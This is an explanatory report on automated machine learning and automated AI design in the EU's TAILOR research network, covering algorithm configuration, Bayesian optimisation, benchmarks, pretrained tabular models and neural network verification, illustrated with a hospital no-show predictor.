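# Automating the design of AI systems: AutoML and AutoAI in the European TAILOR project

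## What TAILOR meant by automated AI, and where the idea came from

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that chooses and tunes a learning method for a given dataset, work that a specialist would otherwise do. Automated AI, or AutoAI, is a broader term for programs that help to design, configure and maintain any AI system, including systems that do not learn from data, such as planners and logic solvers. TAILOR, a European research network on trustworthy AI that ran from 2020 to 2024, made AutoAI one of its five research programmes.

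### The network

TAILOR's full name is Foundations of Trustworthy AI – Integrating Reasoning, Learning and Optimization. It was funded through ICT-48-2020, a call for proposals under the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme. The European Commission thought Europe had good AI laboratories but that their efforts were scattered, and it wanted to connect them. The call text, *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres* on CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, set out plans for up to four networks at about €12 million each, plus a project of about €2 million to coordinate them. In March 2020 the Commission picked five consortia to share €50 million, according to Leiden University's *Major win for CLAIRE in 50 million euro round of “seed funding”* (2020). Linköping University in Sweden coordinated TAILOR, with the computer scientist Fredrik Heintz in charge.

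Published accounts differ on when the project ended. The University of Bologna, a partner, lists 36 months ending on 31 August 2023, with €12 million from the EU, which looks like the original plan. This report uses the later end date given by two other participants, which list the project as finished. CNR-ILC's *TAILOR*, from an Italian research institute, and VUB's *TAILOR*, from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, both give 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024.

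TAILOR had 54 partners from 20 countries, according to the project's report on its first 18 months, which CORDIS hosts. The official grant record, CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable*, lists a coordinator and 58 participants, but five of those participants are affiliated bodies that did not sign the grant agreement, and leaving them out also gives 54. Around 100 more laboratories joined the wider network without becoming partners.

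TAILOR was based on the idea that three branches of AI had become separate and needed to be combined. Learning extracts patterns from data, optimisation searches for the best of many options, and reasoning draws conclusions from knowledge that someone has written down. The project's applicants argued that none of these would produce trustworthy AI alone. Four of the research programmes dealt respectively with trustworthiness, combining the three branches, systems that act, and systems that work among people. The fifth, called "work package 7", dealt with AutoAI. Its leader was Holger Hoos, a professor of machine learning at Leiden University, who had also founded CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories.

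### What a designer has to choose

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments, so that staff can phone them beforehand. It has records of past appointments: the patient's age, the distance to the hospital, how long ago the patient booked, and whether the patient came. A data scientist who builds a predictor from these records has to settle at least the following:

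- How to prepare the data. Some records have blanks, and a raw date is less useful than the day of the week.
- Which learning method to use. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions; a neural network passes the numbers through layers of simple calculating units.
- How to set that method up. Someone has to decide how many questions deep the tree may go, or how large a correction the network makes after each mistake (its learning rate).
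- How to score the result. If one patient in ten fails to come, a program that always predicts attendance is right 90% of the time and of no use to anyone.

Hyperparameters are settings the designer fixes before training, such as the depth of the tree or the learning rate. Training then sets everything else from the data, such as which test the tree applies first. One complete choice of settings is a configuration, and the whole chain from raw records to prediction is a pipeline. To compare configurations fairly, the designer trains each on one part of the records and scores it on another, the validation data. The designer keeps a third part unused until the final test of the best configuration.

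Computers took over the training of models long ago. Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys (2020), in their review *AutonoML*, trace the term "machine learning" to the 1950s, when it was new for a machine to adjust a model without a person doing the calculations. But a typical data scientist still chooses the model, the score and the validation scheme by hand, and preparing the data is notoriously time-consuming.

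Each kind of automation takes over some of these decisions. Algorithm selection means choosing the algorithm that should do best on a given problem, such as the tree or the network. Algorithm configuration looks for the settings that make a given algorithm do best across a set of problems, such as the records of every clinic in the hospital. Combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, or CASH, makes both choices in a single search. Neural architecture search looks only for the structure of a neural network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect.

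All of that falls under AutoML. The hospital probably also has a program that assigns patients to doctors and rooms by searching through possible timetables under a list of rules. This program may not learn anything, but it too has settings, often dozens, that somebody has to choose. Automating that choice is AutoAI rather than AutoML.

### From logic solvers to neural networks

The 2022 draft of TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* traces AutoAI back to work on algorithm selection and configuration in the AI and optimisation communities. Researchers often tested these methods on SAT solvers, which take a logical formula whose variables can be true or false and look for values that make the whole formula true. Engineers use such solvers to check chip designs, among other things. Two good solvers can differ enormously in speed on the same formula, and the one that is faster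 on one formula may be slower on the next.

So it helps to choose a solver separately for each formula. John Rice had described the general problem in 1976, and in the 2000s Lin Xu, Frank Hutter, Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown, then at the University of British Columbia, built SATzilla, a system for SAT. It measures some properties of a formula that are quick to compute, uses them to predict how long each solver would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. Other programs did the same for the settings within a single solver. In *AutoAI (WP 7)*, the slides that introduced the work package, Hoos (2020) lists applications to solvers for logic and for mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers), AI planning systems, and the reshuffling of stacked containers. These early systems automated the choice among existing algorithms and settings,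 and their target, a solver's running time, was easy to measure.

Earlier work had taken a program's design as given. In his 2012 article "Programming by optimization", Hoos proposed including the designer's decisions in the search. Programmers constantly choose between ways of doing something, often on a hunch, and then delete the alternative. Hoos wanted them to keep the alternatives in the code and let an optimiser pick the combination that works best for each use. TAILOR's roadmap describes programming by optimization as the most general form of this line of research.

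Auto-WEKA, which Chris Thornton, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown presented in 2012 and 2013, applied the approach to machine learning. WEKA is a widely used collection of learning methods, and Auto-WEKA solved the CASH problem described above by searching over these methods and their hyperparameters together. The two choices belong together because each method has its own hyperparameters. A neural network, for example, has no tree depth to set. The goal also changed, from finding a faster solver to finding a predictor that does well on patients it has never seen. The search can only estimate that performance from validation data.

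According to TAILOR, AutoML grew directly out of the solver work, and the fact that some of the same people worked on SATzilla and Auto-WEKA supports this. That account also reflects the view from Hoos's side of the field. *Position* (2024), a paper that calls for a more human-centred AutoML, cites Auto-WEKA alongside two 2012 papers by other groups, one by James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio on random search and one by Jasper Snoek and colleagues on tuning with a statistical model of past trials. Those two papers came from within machine learning and owed little to SAT solvers, so AutoML probably had more than one origin.

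The AutoML challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2015, gave the field a common test. Entrants submitted a program, and the organisers ran it on datasets the entrants had not seen, with a time limit and no human help, so a method that needed manual adjustment for each new problem would fail. The draft roadmap credits the challenges with bringing AutoML to maturity. Over the same years, the search widened from the learning method to the whole pipeline, including data preparation.

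Neural architecture search became prominent after 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to generate the structures of others. Until then, most tools had chosen among methods that people had designed, whereas this program could put together new structures. In its basic form, the and search has to train every candidate network before scoring it. This came to require so much computing power that researchers began to publish tables of precomputed results, so that others could test a search method by looking up scores instead of training thousands of networks.

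By 2020, programs could choose a method, its settings, much of the pipeline and the structure of a network. Nearly all of this happens before anyone uses the system. Kedziora and colleagues found that most AutoML research was on model development, with a little on data preparation, and that work on deployment and maintenance was recent. They distinguished automation, in which a program builds a good model with little human help, from autonomy, in which it also keeps adjusting the model as circumstances change.

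### Why TAILOR wanted it

Hoos presented the work package on 4 September 2020, three days after the project's official start. On one slide, Hoos asked whether the success of AutoML meant "mission accomplished?" and answered that it was just the beginning. Automation would ease the shortage of experts. It would also let people without AI training build, deploy and maintain good systems, which Hoos called democratisation. The labour-intensive parts of building an AI system are also the error-prone parts, so automating them should make the system more robust and trustworthy.

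The first reason is hard to dispute. The likely beneficiaries named in TAILOR's draft roadmap are small and medium-sized companies and public institutions that cannot afford to hire highly qualified specialists. A hospital could be one such institution.

Wider access was more doubtful, at least at the time. Although AutoAI tools were meant to replace expertise, the same draft acknowledges that existing ones were often built for research and could take substantial AutoAI expertise to use. Kedziora and colleagues list "inappropriate or unethical usage as a result of ML illiteracy" among the risks of automating the field. Users who lack the expertise to build a model may also be unable to tell when it is unsuitable.

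Automation prevents some errors but not others. A program will always keep its test data separate, which a tired person may forget to do. But suppose the hospital's records have a column for "reason for absence", which staff fill in only after a patient has failed to come. A search guided only by scores will use that column and report a nearly perfect predictor, which will be worthless before the appointment, when the column is still empty. A receptionist would see the problem at once. TAILOR's researchers accepted that such knowledge matters. The draft calls for domain knowledge in AutoAI systems and for a range of settings between full automation and a fully human-driven process. Hoos had also endorsed a modest version of the goal as a co-author of De Bie, De Raedt and colleagues (2021), which says that automation in data science is meant to help data scientists and transform their work,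 "not to replace them".

### The three promises

The draft roadmap turns these hopes into an objective that one can check. Its general aim is that people without specialised training should benefit from the best AI techniques with limited help from experts. Under that aim, AutoAI is to contribute to trustworthy AI by automatically doing three things:

1. detecting that an AI system is no longer reliable for the task it was built for;
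2. adapting the system to new conditions;
3. making trade-offs between different goals.

The first two promises concern the period after launch, where AutoML had done least. Suppose the hospital moves half its appointments to video calls. Distance from the hospital is no longer a good clue, so the predictor gets worse even though the software hasn't changed. Researchers call this kind of change in the incoming data drift. To fulfil the first promise, a program would have to detect the decline before the staff lose patience with the predictions. The second would require it to respond by retraining the model, searching again for better settings, or switching to another method. TAILOR's researchers imagined an AutoAI "supervisor" that monitors a working system and adjusts it. If it cannot adapt well enough to guarantee safe use, it warns the user to call in a human expert, so the hospital would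 still need to have one available.

The third promise is the least clear. The draft's example is a trade-off "between aspects such as explainability and simplicity", an odd pair because simple models are usually easier to explain. A longer list later in the draft is clearer. It gives trade-offs between accuracy and explainability, robustness, fairness or computing demands, and between false alarms and missed cases. For the hospital, a false alarm means a needless phone call, and a missed case leaves a doctor with an empty slot.

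"Making" a trade-off could mean two things. A program can work out the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another, and show it to the hospital. Or it can pick one design from that set by itself, but then someone has to judge how many needless calls an empty slot is worth, because no dataset contains that number. Both tasks need a usable measure of every goal. According to the draft, the related idea of "trustworthiness by design" also depends on "meaningful and reliable metrics". Computing time is easy to measure, but fairness has several definitions that can conflict. TAILOR's researchers judged methods for handling several goals at once to be "still in their infancy".

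## How a program searches for a good design

An AutoAI program must be able to find a good design before it can adapt a system or trade off its goals. This search is the oldest part of the field, and it starts from a precise definition of "good".

### Stating the problem

The hospital's timetabling program has dozens of settings. Write θ for one configuration and Θ for the set of all possible configurations. Π is a collection of problems to practise on, say the timetables for each week of last year, and π is any one of them. The cost c(θ, π) measures whatever the hospital wants to keep low, such as the seconds the program needs to solve week π with configuration θ. Algorithm configuration means finding the configuration with the lowest total cost:

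θ* ∈ argmin over θ ∈ Θ of Σ c(θ, π), summed over all π ∈ Π

*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) gives this formula, using a SAT solver as the example and running time as the cost. Because the formula uses a sum, settings that are excellent for one week and terrible for the rest rank below settings that are decent throughout.

This approach assumes that last year's timetables resemble next year's, which are the ones the hospital cares about. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022) makes this assumption explicit by treating the practice problems as a sample from a wider distribution. If the hospital opens a second site, last year's weeks may be a poor sample.

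The formula is the same whatever the algorithm does. For example, *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) uses it for neural network verification, which means proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given range.

The no-show predictor needs a slightly different formula, for choosing method and settings together (CASH). The score comes from validation data, usually through cross-validation: cut the records into k equal parts, train on all but one, measure the loss (such as the share of wrong predictions) on the part left out, and repeat until each part has had its turn. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, defined CASH as minimising the average of these losses. In slightly simplified notation:

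(A*, λ*) ∈ argmin over A ∈ 𝒜 and λ ∈ Λ(A) of (1/k) Σ L(A, λ, Tᵢ, Vᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, k

Here 𝒜 is the set of methods, and Λ(A) is the set of hyperparameter settings that method A can take. L is the loss when the program trains A with settings λ on the training records Tᵢ and scores it on the validation records Vᵢ.

Thornton and colleagues also pointed out that the choice of method can be treated as a hyperparameter that determines which others apply. This makes CASH a single configuration problem, so tools built for tuning solvers can work on it.

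There are a very large number of designs to search, though. Auto-WEKA covered 39 classification methods, some of which combine up to five others, plus ways of choosing which columns to use. Together, these had 786 hyperparameters. Even with at most ten values for each, there are more than 10⁴⁷ possible settings, most of which combine five methods. No computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

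### Choosing the next trial

One trial can take minutes or hours, so it is worth spending a little computing on deciding what to try. Bayesian optimisation does this in a loop:

1. Train one configuration and measure its loss.
2. Add the result to the record of all trials so far.
3. Update the surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the loss of untried configurations from that record.
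4. Use the surrogate to pick the next configuration, and start again.

The surrogate has to produce a predicted loss μ and an uncertainty σ for each candidate. SMAC, one of the two optimisers in Auto-WEKA, gets both from a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each predict the loss separately. The average of the predictions is μ, and σ measures how much they vary.

Picking the candidate with the lowest μ would keep the search close to what has already worked. Picking the highest σ would send it wandering. Expected improvement combines the two. It is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the lowest loss so far, b, counting zero whenever it fails to beat it. If the surrogate's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, there is a simple formula:

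EI = σ · [u · Φ(u) + φ(u)], where u = (b − μ) / σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the hospital's best predictor so far has a loss of 20. One candidate is a decision tree much like those already tried, with a predicted loss of 19 and an uncertainty of 1, which gives an expected improvement of about 1.08. Another is a kind of neural network that the program has hardly explored, with a predicted loss of 21 and an uncertainty of 5. Its predicted loss is worse than the current best, but its expected improvement is higher, at about 1.53, so the program tries the network. If the result is bad, the surrogate will predict higher losses for similar networks, and the search will move elsewhere.

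The surrogate can be wrong, so SMAC picks every second configuration at random. To save time, it first tests a new configuration on one part of the data and drops it at once if it does worse there than the current best.

Thornton and colleagues compared Auto-WEKA with a random search over a grid of settings on 21 datasets. The random search used about 400 hours of processor time per dataset and Auto-WEKA used 120, yet Auto-WEKA found a lower cross-validated loss on 20 of the 21. Its lead was smaller on test data that neither search had used, with 15 wins, three ties and three losses. This is expected, because a search through so many configurations will find some that suit the validation data by luck. The risk of this is greatest when a dataset has few records, and Auto-WEKA did best on all 11 of the largest datasets.

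### Stopping bad trials early

Another way to save time is to stop training configurations that look bad. In successive halving, the program gives every configuration a little training, keeps the best, and gives those more. Despite the name, it often keeps a third instead of a half. With 27 configurations it goes like this:

| Round | Configurations | Units of training each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
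| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

The total is 108 units, compared with 729 for training all 27 configurations fully. It falls to 81 if the program can resume training each round instead of starting over.

Early results can mislead. Suppose one of the 27 configurations is a neural network with a low learning rate. It makes only small corrections, so after one unit its loss is 35, and a dozen others are already below 30. Only nine survive the round, so the program drops it. With 27 units it would have reached a loss of 15, while the eventual winner stops at 18. The program can't detect this mistake because it never trained the network that far. *Hyper-Tune* (2022) warns that this can happen when the first round of training is too short.

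A longer first round would help, but the same budget would then cover fewer configurations. Nobody knows in advance which matters more for a given dataset. *Hyperband* (Li and colleagues, 2016) therefore runs successive halving several times, varying the number of configurations and how many units each starts with. By the formula in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a maximum of 27 units gives four runs: 27 configurations starting with 1 unit each, 12 starting with 3, 6 starting with 9, and 4 that get the full 27 from the start. Together they use 423 units, still well under 729. But each run draws new configurations at random, so one that improves slowly survives only if it happens to be drawn in a run with a longer first round.

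### Learning from earlier datasets

All of these methods start from nothing on each new dataset. A data scientist who has built ten no-show predictors would start the eleventh with whatever worked before, and meta-learning is an attempt to automate this.

Auto-sklearn, a successor to Auto-WEKA written in Python, stored 208 datasets with a good pipeline for each. According to *AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2022), the program computed 38 numbers that summarised a new dataset, such as its number of rows, and found the 25 stored datasets with the closest numbers. It tried their pipelines first, then continued the search with Bayesian optimisation.

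The closest dataset is hard to identify because the program needs to know whether the same pipelines will do well on two datasets, and it can't measure that without running them. Two hospitals could have tables of the same size, with the same share of missing values, yet distance could matter a great deal in one and hardly at all in the other.

Even the same table can be used for two different problems. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) describes two analysts with the same table of bank transactions. One wants to find fraud among past transactions, and the other wants to stop it in new ones. The second analyst has to test on transactions later than the training data, and a model that looks good in the first task may fail in the second. No summary of the table would show this difference. Dataset names don't reliably identify the problem either. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker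 and colleagues, 2025) found that different benchmarks often used the same name for datasets with different columns, or even a different quantity to predict.

Auto-sklearn's developers later stopped using similarity between datasets to choose the pipelines a search tries first. Version 2 starts every search with the same fixed list of pipelines, chosen because between them they do well across hundreds of datasets.

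### What the AutoML Benchmark found

Earlier comparisons of AutoML tools had given some tools more time than others, or set them up to pursue the wrong goal. The AutoML Benchmark (AMLB) was designed to be fairer, and two of its authors had TAILOR funding. Gijsbers and colleagues worked with the developers of nine open-source frameworks and ran the frameworks on 71 classification tasks (predicting a category) and 33 regression tasks (predicting a number), with time limits of one hour and four hours. Most of the runs date from June 2023 and some from September 2021, so the results reflect the field as it was during TAILOR.

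Amazon's AutoGluon had the best average rank in almost every setting, though its lead over the runner-up was usually too small to be statistically significant. Most of the other frameworks were close together. AutoGluon achieved its rank without searching for a pipeline or tuning hyperparameters. It trained a preset list of models, fed their predictions into a second layer of models, and combined the results.

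Increasing the search time from one hour to four improved results only slightly. Gijsbers and colleagues suspect that the other frameworks had reached the limits of their search spaces. If the best design is a stack of models and the program can't build stacks, more time won't help.

In its most accurate mode, AutoGluon was among the slowest frameworks at making predictions, because every prediction has to pass through all those models. Prediction speeds differed between frameworks by several orders of magnitude. Slow predictions would be fine for a hospital that scores tomorrow's appointments overnight, but not for a website that has to respond while a customer waits. For such cases, AutoGluon had faster modes that were somewhat less accurate.

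Frameworks also failed outright, mostly by running out of memory or time on large datasets. Several produced nothing when one category was very rare. MLJAR had 284 failures, nearly all from three bugs. A crash may be worse than a mediocre model for people without training, who were supposed to benefit most from AutoML but are the least able to fix one.

AMLB left out data with a time order and data with repeated measurements because most frameworks did not support them. The hospital's records have both, since the hospital wants to predict future appointments from past ones and many patients come back. So the benchmark is better evidence about AutoML in general than about the hospital's case.

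### Models that need no search

Pretrained tabular models have since overtaken most of this. Each is a neural network trained once, in advance, to make predictions from tables. The hospital gives the network past appointments with their outcomes and new appointments without them as one input, and it returns predictions in a single pass. The network does not train on the hospital's data in the usual sense, and there is no method to choose and nothing to tune.

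The learning happens beforehand, on artificial tables. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM*, describe how Google Research built one such model:

1. A generator draws a random diagram of which columns influence which, and fills a table according to it, with missing values and noise.
2. The program hides the outcome in some of the rows.
3. The network predicts the hidden outcomes from the rest of the table.
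4. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, and the process repeats with a new table.

After training on enough artificial tables, the network can do well only if it has a general procedure for working out, from the labelled rows, how the columns relate to the outcome. This is meta-learning without the similarity problem, since the network never has to look up the nearest earlier dataset. Artificial tables also can't overlap with a benchmark's datasets. Auto-sklearn 2 had learned from many of the datasets in AMLB, so Gijsbers and colleagues had to leave it out of the benchmark's main ranking. Developers who use artificial tables can still adjust the generator until their scores go up.

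The best-known series of these models is TabPFN. Frank Hutter, who co-developed Auto-WEKA, now works on it at the company Prior Labs. The amount of data the models can handle has grown quickly, according to *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026). The first version could handle a thousand rows of clean numbers. The second could handle 10,000 and was the first such model to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees, which had been the default choice for decades. Gradient-boosted trees are sequences of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, can handle a million rows.

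TabArena, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating, shows the change. Erickson and colleagues checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept only 51, mostly because the others were duplicates, were not really tables, or had no real prediction task behind them. When they launched it in 2025, TabPFN's second version led on small datasets, but for larger ones the best results still came from tuning many configurations and combining them. Three of the top four models owed their places to the combining. By September 2026, Kong and colleagues reported these ratings:

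| System | Work for each new dataset | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | one pass, no tuning | 1769 | 2055 |
| AutoGluon 1.5 | up to four hours | 1670 | 1851 |
| TabPFN-3 | one pass, no tuning | 1642 | 1867 |
| AutoGluon 1.4 | up to four hours | 1622 | 1732 |
| AutoGluon 1.3 | up to four hours | 1476 | 1647 |

These are Elo ratings, as in chess, with an untuned random forest at 1000. A gap of 400 points means the stronger system should win ten times for every loss. AutoGluon gained about 200 points in two versions and still fell behind. Some of that gain came from the new approach, because AutoGluon 1.5 includes a pretrained model among those it combines, according to *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026).

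In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from the same month, Prior Labs reports that its newest model scores 84 points above TabFM and 130 above AutoGluon 1.6, and takes a fifth of AutoGluon's time. A 130-point lead means winning about two comparisons in three, so a user with a few hours to spare might still try AutoGluon as well.

TabArena leaves out data with a time order and data in groups. In June 2026 Purucker and colleagues tested 11 models on 142 datasets that include such cases. In a grouped test, the model has to predict for a group that was not in its training data, such as a new hospital. On datasets of up to 100,000 rows, pretrained models generally matched or beat tuned conventional ones. They fell behind on larger datasets and on grouped data. Time order made no clear difference once dataset size was taken into account, which is good news for the no-show predictor. Several of the researchers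 also build TabPFN and TabICLv2, so they had no incentive to find these weaknesses.

*TabPFN-3.5* closes much of the gap. It ranks first overall on the same benchmark, though tuned neural networks still do better on the grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets. It matches the best of these networks on grouped and time-ordered data when tables above 100,000 rows are excluded.

For TAILOR's aim of opening AI to people without training, pretrained models such as TabPFN-3.5 are a bigger step than any improvement in search. A receptionist who can export a spreadsheet could in principle get a strong predictor in seconds. Somebody still has to spot the "reason for absence" column, since a pretrained model will use it as readily as any other. Anyone may download TabPFN-3.5 for research or evaluation, but production use requires a commercial agreement, whereas AutoGluon is open source.

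Search is also still in use. *TabFM-Auto* (Fu and colleagues, 2026), which had the highest TabArena ratings in September 2026, uses language models to search for better ways to prepare the data for TabFM. Choosing settings for the hospital's timetabling program still requires search too. A pretrained tabular model can serve as the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation, a use that Prior Labs lists for TabPFN, but each trial still involves running the program and timing it.

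## What TAILOR's five tasks aimed for and produced

TAILOR divided its AutoAI programme into five tasks, each led by one institution. Hoos presented them in September 2020. The same tasks and leaders appear in TAILOR's slides for the work package's 15th seminar, when the last deliverables had already gone to reviewers.

| Task | Leader | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML in the wild | University of Freiburg | Help non-experts use AutoML on their own data |
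| Beyond standard supervised learning | Leiden University | Extend AutoML beyond learning from labelled examples |
| Self-monitoring AI systems | Leiden University | Notice when a working system stops being reliable |
| Multi-objective AutoAI | Inria Saclay | Search for designs that balance several goals |
| Ever-learning AutoAI | Eindhoven University of Technology | Keep adapting a system as its data change |

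It isn't always clear which research belongs to the project. EU-funded papers normally acknowledge the grant by number, which for TAILOR is 952215. But the project's research groups also held other grants, and some of their closely related papers don't mention TAILOR.

### Bringing AutoML to its users

Freiburg's task was for people who have data and know what they want to predict but don't know which method or settings to use. The University of Freiburg reports that its machine-learning lab organised four conferences and workshops, an online course and an autumn school. Together with talks, these reached more than 2,000 participants, and users were downloading the lab's tools over 4,000 times a day.

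Neither number measures how many non-experts ended up with a working model. The participants included researchers and students, and downloads of this kind of software often come from other programs that reinstall it automatically.

The lab also lists four papers, written with other TAILOR partners, on benchmarks that reduce the computing that AutoML research needs. Besides storing results, such a benchmark can use a surrogate model to predict the outcome for settings nobody has run. The lab doesn't give the papers' titles, but one is probably NAS-Bench-Suite, a collection of benchmarks for neural architecture search that Freiburg researchers co-wrote. TAILOR's draft roadmap describes it as the culmination of this line of work. The AutoML Benchmark, two of whose authors had TAILOR funding, met a similar need for a way to benchmark complete AutoML tools.

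Another paper, also untitled in Freiburg's account, showed how to use expert knowledge in a search. The likely candidates are πBO (2022) and PriorBand (2023), both co-written by Hutter. CORDIS lists both as publications of another EU-funded project, *Interactive and Explainable Human-Centered AutoML*, so TAILOR would at most share the credit.

πBO adds one factor to Bayesian optimisation. The user states, as a probability distribution π, where good settings are likely to be. The program then picks the configuration x with the highest value of

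EI(x) · π(x)^(β/n)

EI is the expected improvement, n is the number of trials so far, and β sets how much weight the user's opinion gets. In the earlier example, a decision tree had an expected improvement of 1.08 and a neural network 1.53. Suppose a data scientist thinks the tree is twice as likely to be the best choice, and β is 10. After 10 trials the exponent is 1, so the tree's value doubles to 2.16 and the program tries it. The opinion counts for less as trials accumulate, so a wrong hunch slows the search but doesn't ruin it. If the same choice came up after 100 trials, the exponent would be 0.1 and the tree's value only 1.16, so the program would try the network.

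This helps users who have opinions about settings. But a distribution over learning rates or tree depths can't express knowledge about the data, such as what a receptionist knows about the "reason for absence" column.

### Learning without the right answers

Supervised learning uses examples with known answers, such as past appointments marked as kept or missed. Many problems have no such answers. The hospital might want to group patients by similar needs, but its records contain no correct grouping to compare with. A CASH search minimises a loss on validation data, so someone would first have to decide what counts as a good grouping.

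Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, does provide a score. But two runs with identical settings can end very differently, so a search has to test each configuration several times. According to TAILOR's draft roadmap, the field also had no recognised set of benchmark tasks for reinforcement learning.

Public results from this task are hard to find. None appear in the work package's slides or the AutoAI chapter of the draft roadmap, although there may be papers elsewhere. The closest is a paper on reinforcement learning that the University of Freiburg lists under its own task. The lab says the paper showed how algorithms can benefit from meta-learning and from information about their context, but gives no figures.

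### Watching a system at work

Leiden's other task was about the roadmap's idea of an AutoAI supervisor. At the hospital it might work like this:

1. Each week, compare the predictions with who actually came.
2. If the predictions have become clearly worse, retrain the model or change its settings.
3. Test the new version on recent appointments that it has not trained on.
4. If it is still not good enough, switch it off and alert someone.

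Somebody has to define "good enough" in advance, and the hospital needs a fallback for when the model is off. The draft roadmap describes the supervisor as a possibility and doesn't report that anyone built one. There is a need for it, though. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, describes it as common for a deployed model to get worse because the data or operating conditions change (*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, 2025).

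A supervisor of this kind finds problems after they have begun, whereas neural network verification tries to rule some of them out beforehand. In TAILOR-funded work, Matthias König and colleagues at Leiden, Oxford and Aachen used algorithm configuration to improve a verifier (*Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*).

Their networks classify images. Tiny changes to an image, sometimes too small for a person to see, can make the network give the wrong answer. To prove that this can't happen for a given image, a verifier starts from the largest change allowed to each pixel, ε. For any image x within that limit, let g(x) be the network's score for the correct category minus its score for a rival. If g(x) is above zero for every such x, no allowed change can make the network choose that rival.

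Finding the exact minimum of g is NP-complete, so it can take far too long for large networks. The difficulty comes from the curved function that each neuron applies to its input. The verifier therefore encloses each curve between two straight lines and combines the lines layer by layer. This gives g*, a lower bound on the true minimum of g. If g* is above zero for every rival category, the network is provably robust for that image, but if g* is below zero, the result is inconclusive.

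Suppose the true minimum is 0.4, so the network is robust. Loosely fitting lines might give a bound of −0.3, and the proof would fail even though the network is robust. Better lines might give a bound of 0.1, which is enough to prove robustness.

The verifier, CROWN, normally uses a fixed procedure to decide where each line touches its curve. König and colleagues replaced this with a search controlled by two settings, a starting point and a multiplier that moves the point if the line would cut through the curve. SMAC, the optimiser from Auto-WEKA, chose the settings in 150 trials for each image. Because SMAC tuned the verifier on the problem being solved, the method did not rely on new problems resembling old ones, but each proof required many more computations.

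König and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network and ε, with 100 images each. The average lower bound improved by 25%, but the number of certified images rose only from 252 to 260 out of 1,600, because most of the bounds had been so far below zero that even a large improvement left them negative. In the most extreme case, the average bound rose from −15.6 to −5.5, and the verifier could certify one more image out of 100. That case also accounts for much of the 25% average. The paper divides each gain by the new bound, which gives an improvement of 184% for this case and an average of about 14% for the other 15 combinations.

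### The state of verification in 2026

Neural network verifiers now settle most of the problems in their field's annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools took part. A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each of the 24 main benchmarks got 100.

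α,β-CROWN, which builds on CROWN, won with a score of 2,344 out of 2,400 and settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. When a bound is inconclusive, it splits the range of inputs into smaller pieces and tries again on each, because straight lines fit a short stretch of curve more closely. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that looks for counterexamples and computes bounds without splitting, settled 1,551 problems.

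These results don't mean that verification works for every network. Nearly a third of the problems came from one benchmark of text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model.

Automated configuration may have helped the winner, α,β-CROWN, but there is no direct evidence of this. In 2026, Konstantin Kaulen and Hoos published a paper on configuring the tool automatically, and RWTH Aachen, where both work, is among the organisations listed for it. But the competition team came entirely from the University of Illinois, and Ladner and colleagues don't report that its entry used settings found this way. They suggest reducing tuning in future competitions, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, already requires none.

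The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored a similar 2,279 through another form of automation. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

For the hospital, a verifier could prove that a small error in a patient's recorded distance would not change a prediction. The proof would not show that the prediction was right or reveal that video appointments had made distance irrelevant, so it can't replace the supervisor's weekly check.

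### Choosing between goals

Inria's centre at Saclay, near Paris, led the task on optimising for several goals at once. For example, a search for the hospital's predictor might produce three models. Each model's fairness gap is the difference between two groups of patients in the share of missed appointments it predicts.

| Model | Error | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 10 points |
| B | 9% | 3 points |
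| C | 10% | 5 points |

B beats C on both goals, so the program can discard C without human input. That leaves A and B as the Pareto front. A makes fewer errors and B treats the groups more equally, but the program can't determine from the data which matters more.

The hospital could decide that one point of fairness gap counts w times as much as one point of error. The total penalty is 8 + 10w for A and 9 + 3w for B, so A is better only if w is below 1/7. Or the hospital could rule out any gap above 5 points and choose the most accurate remaining model, which is B.

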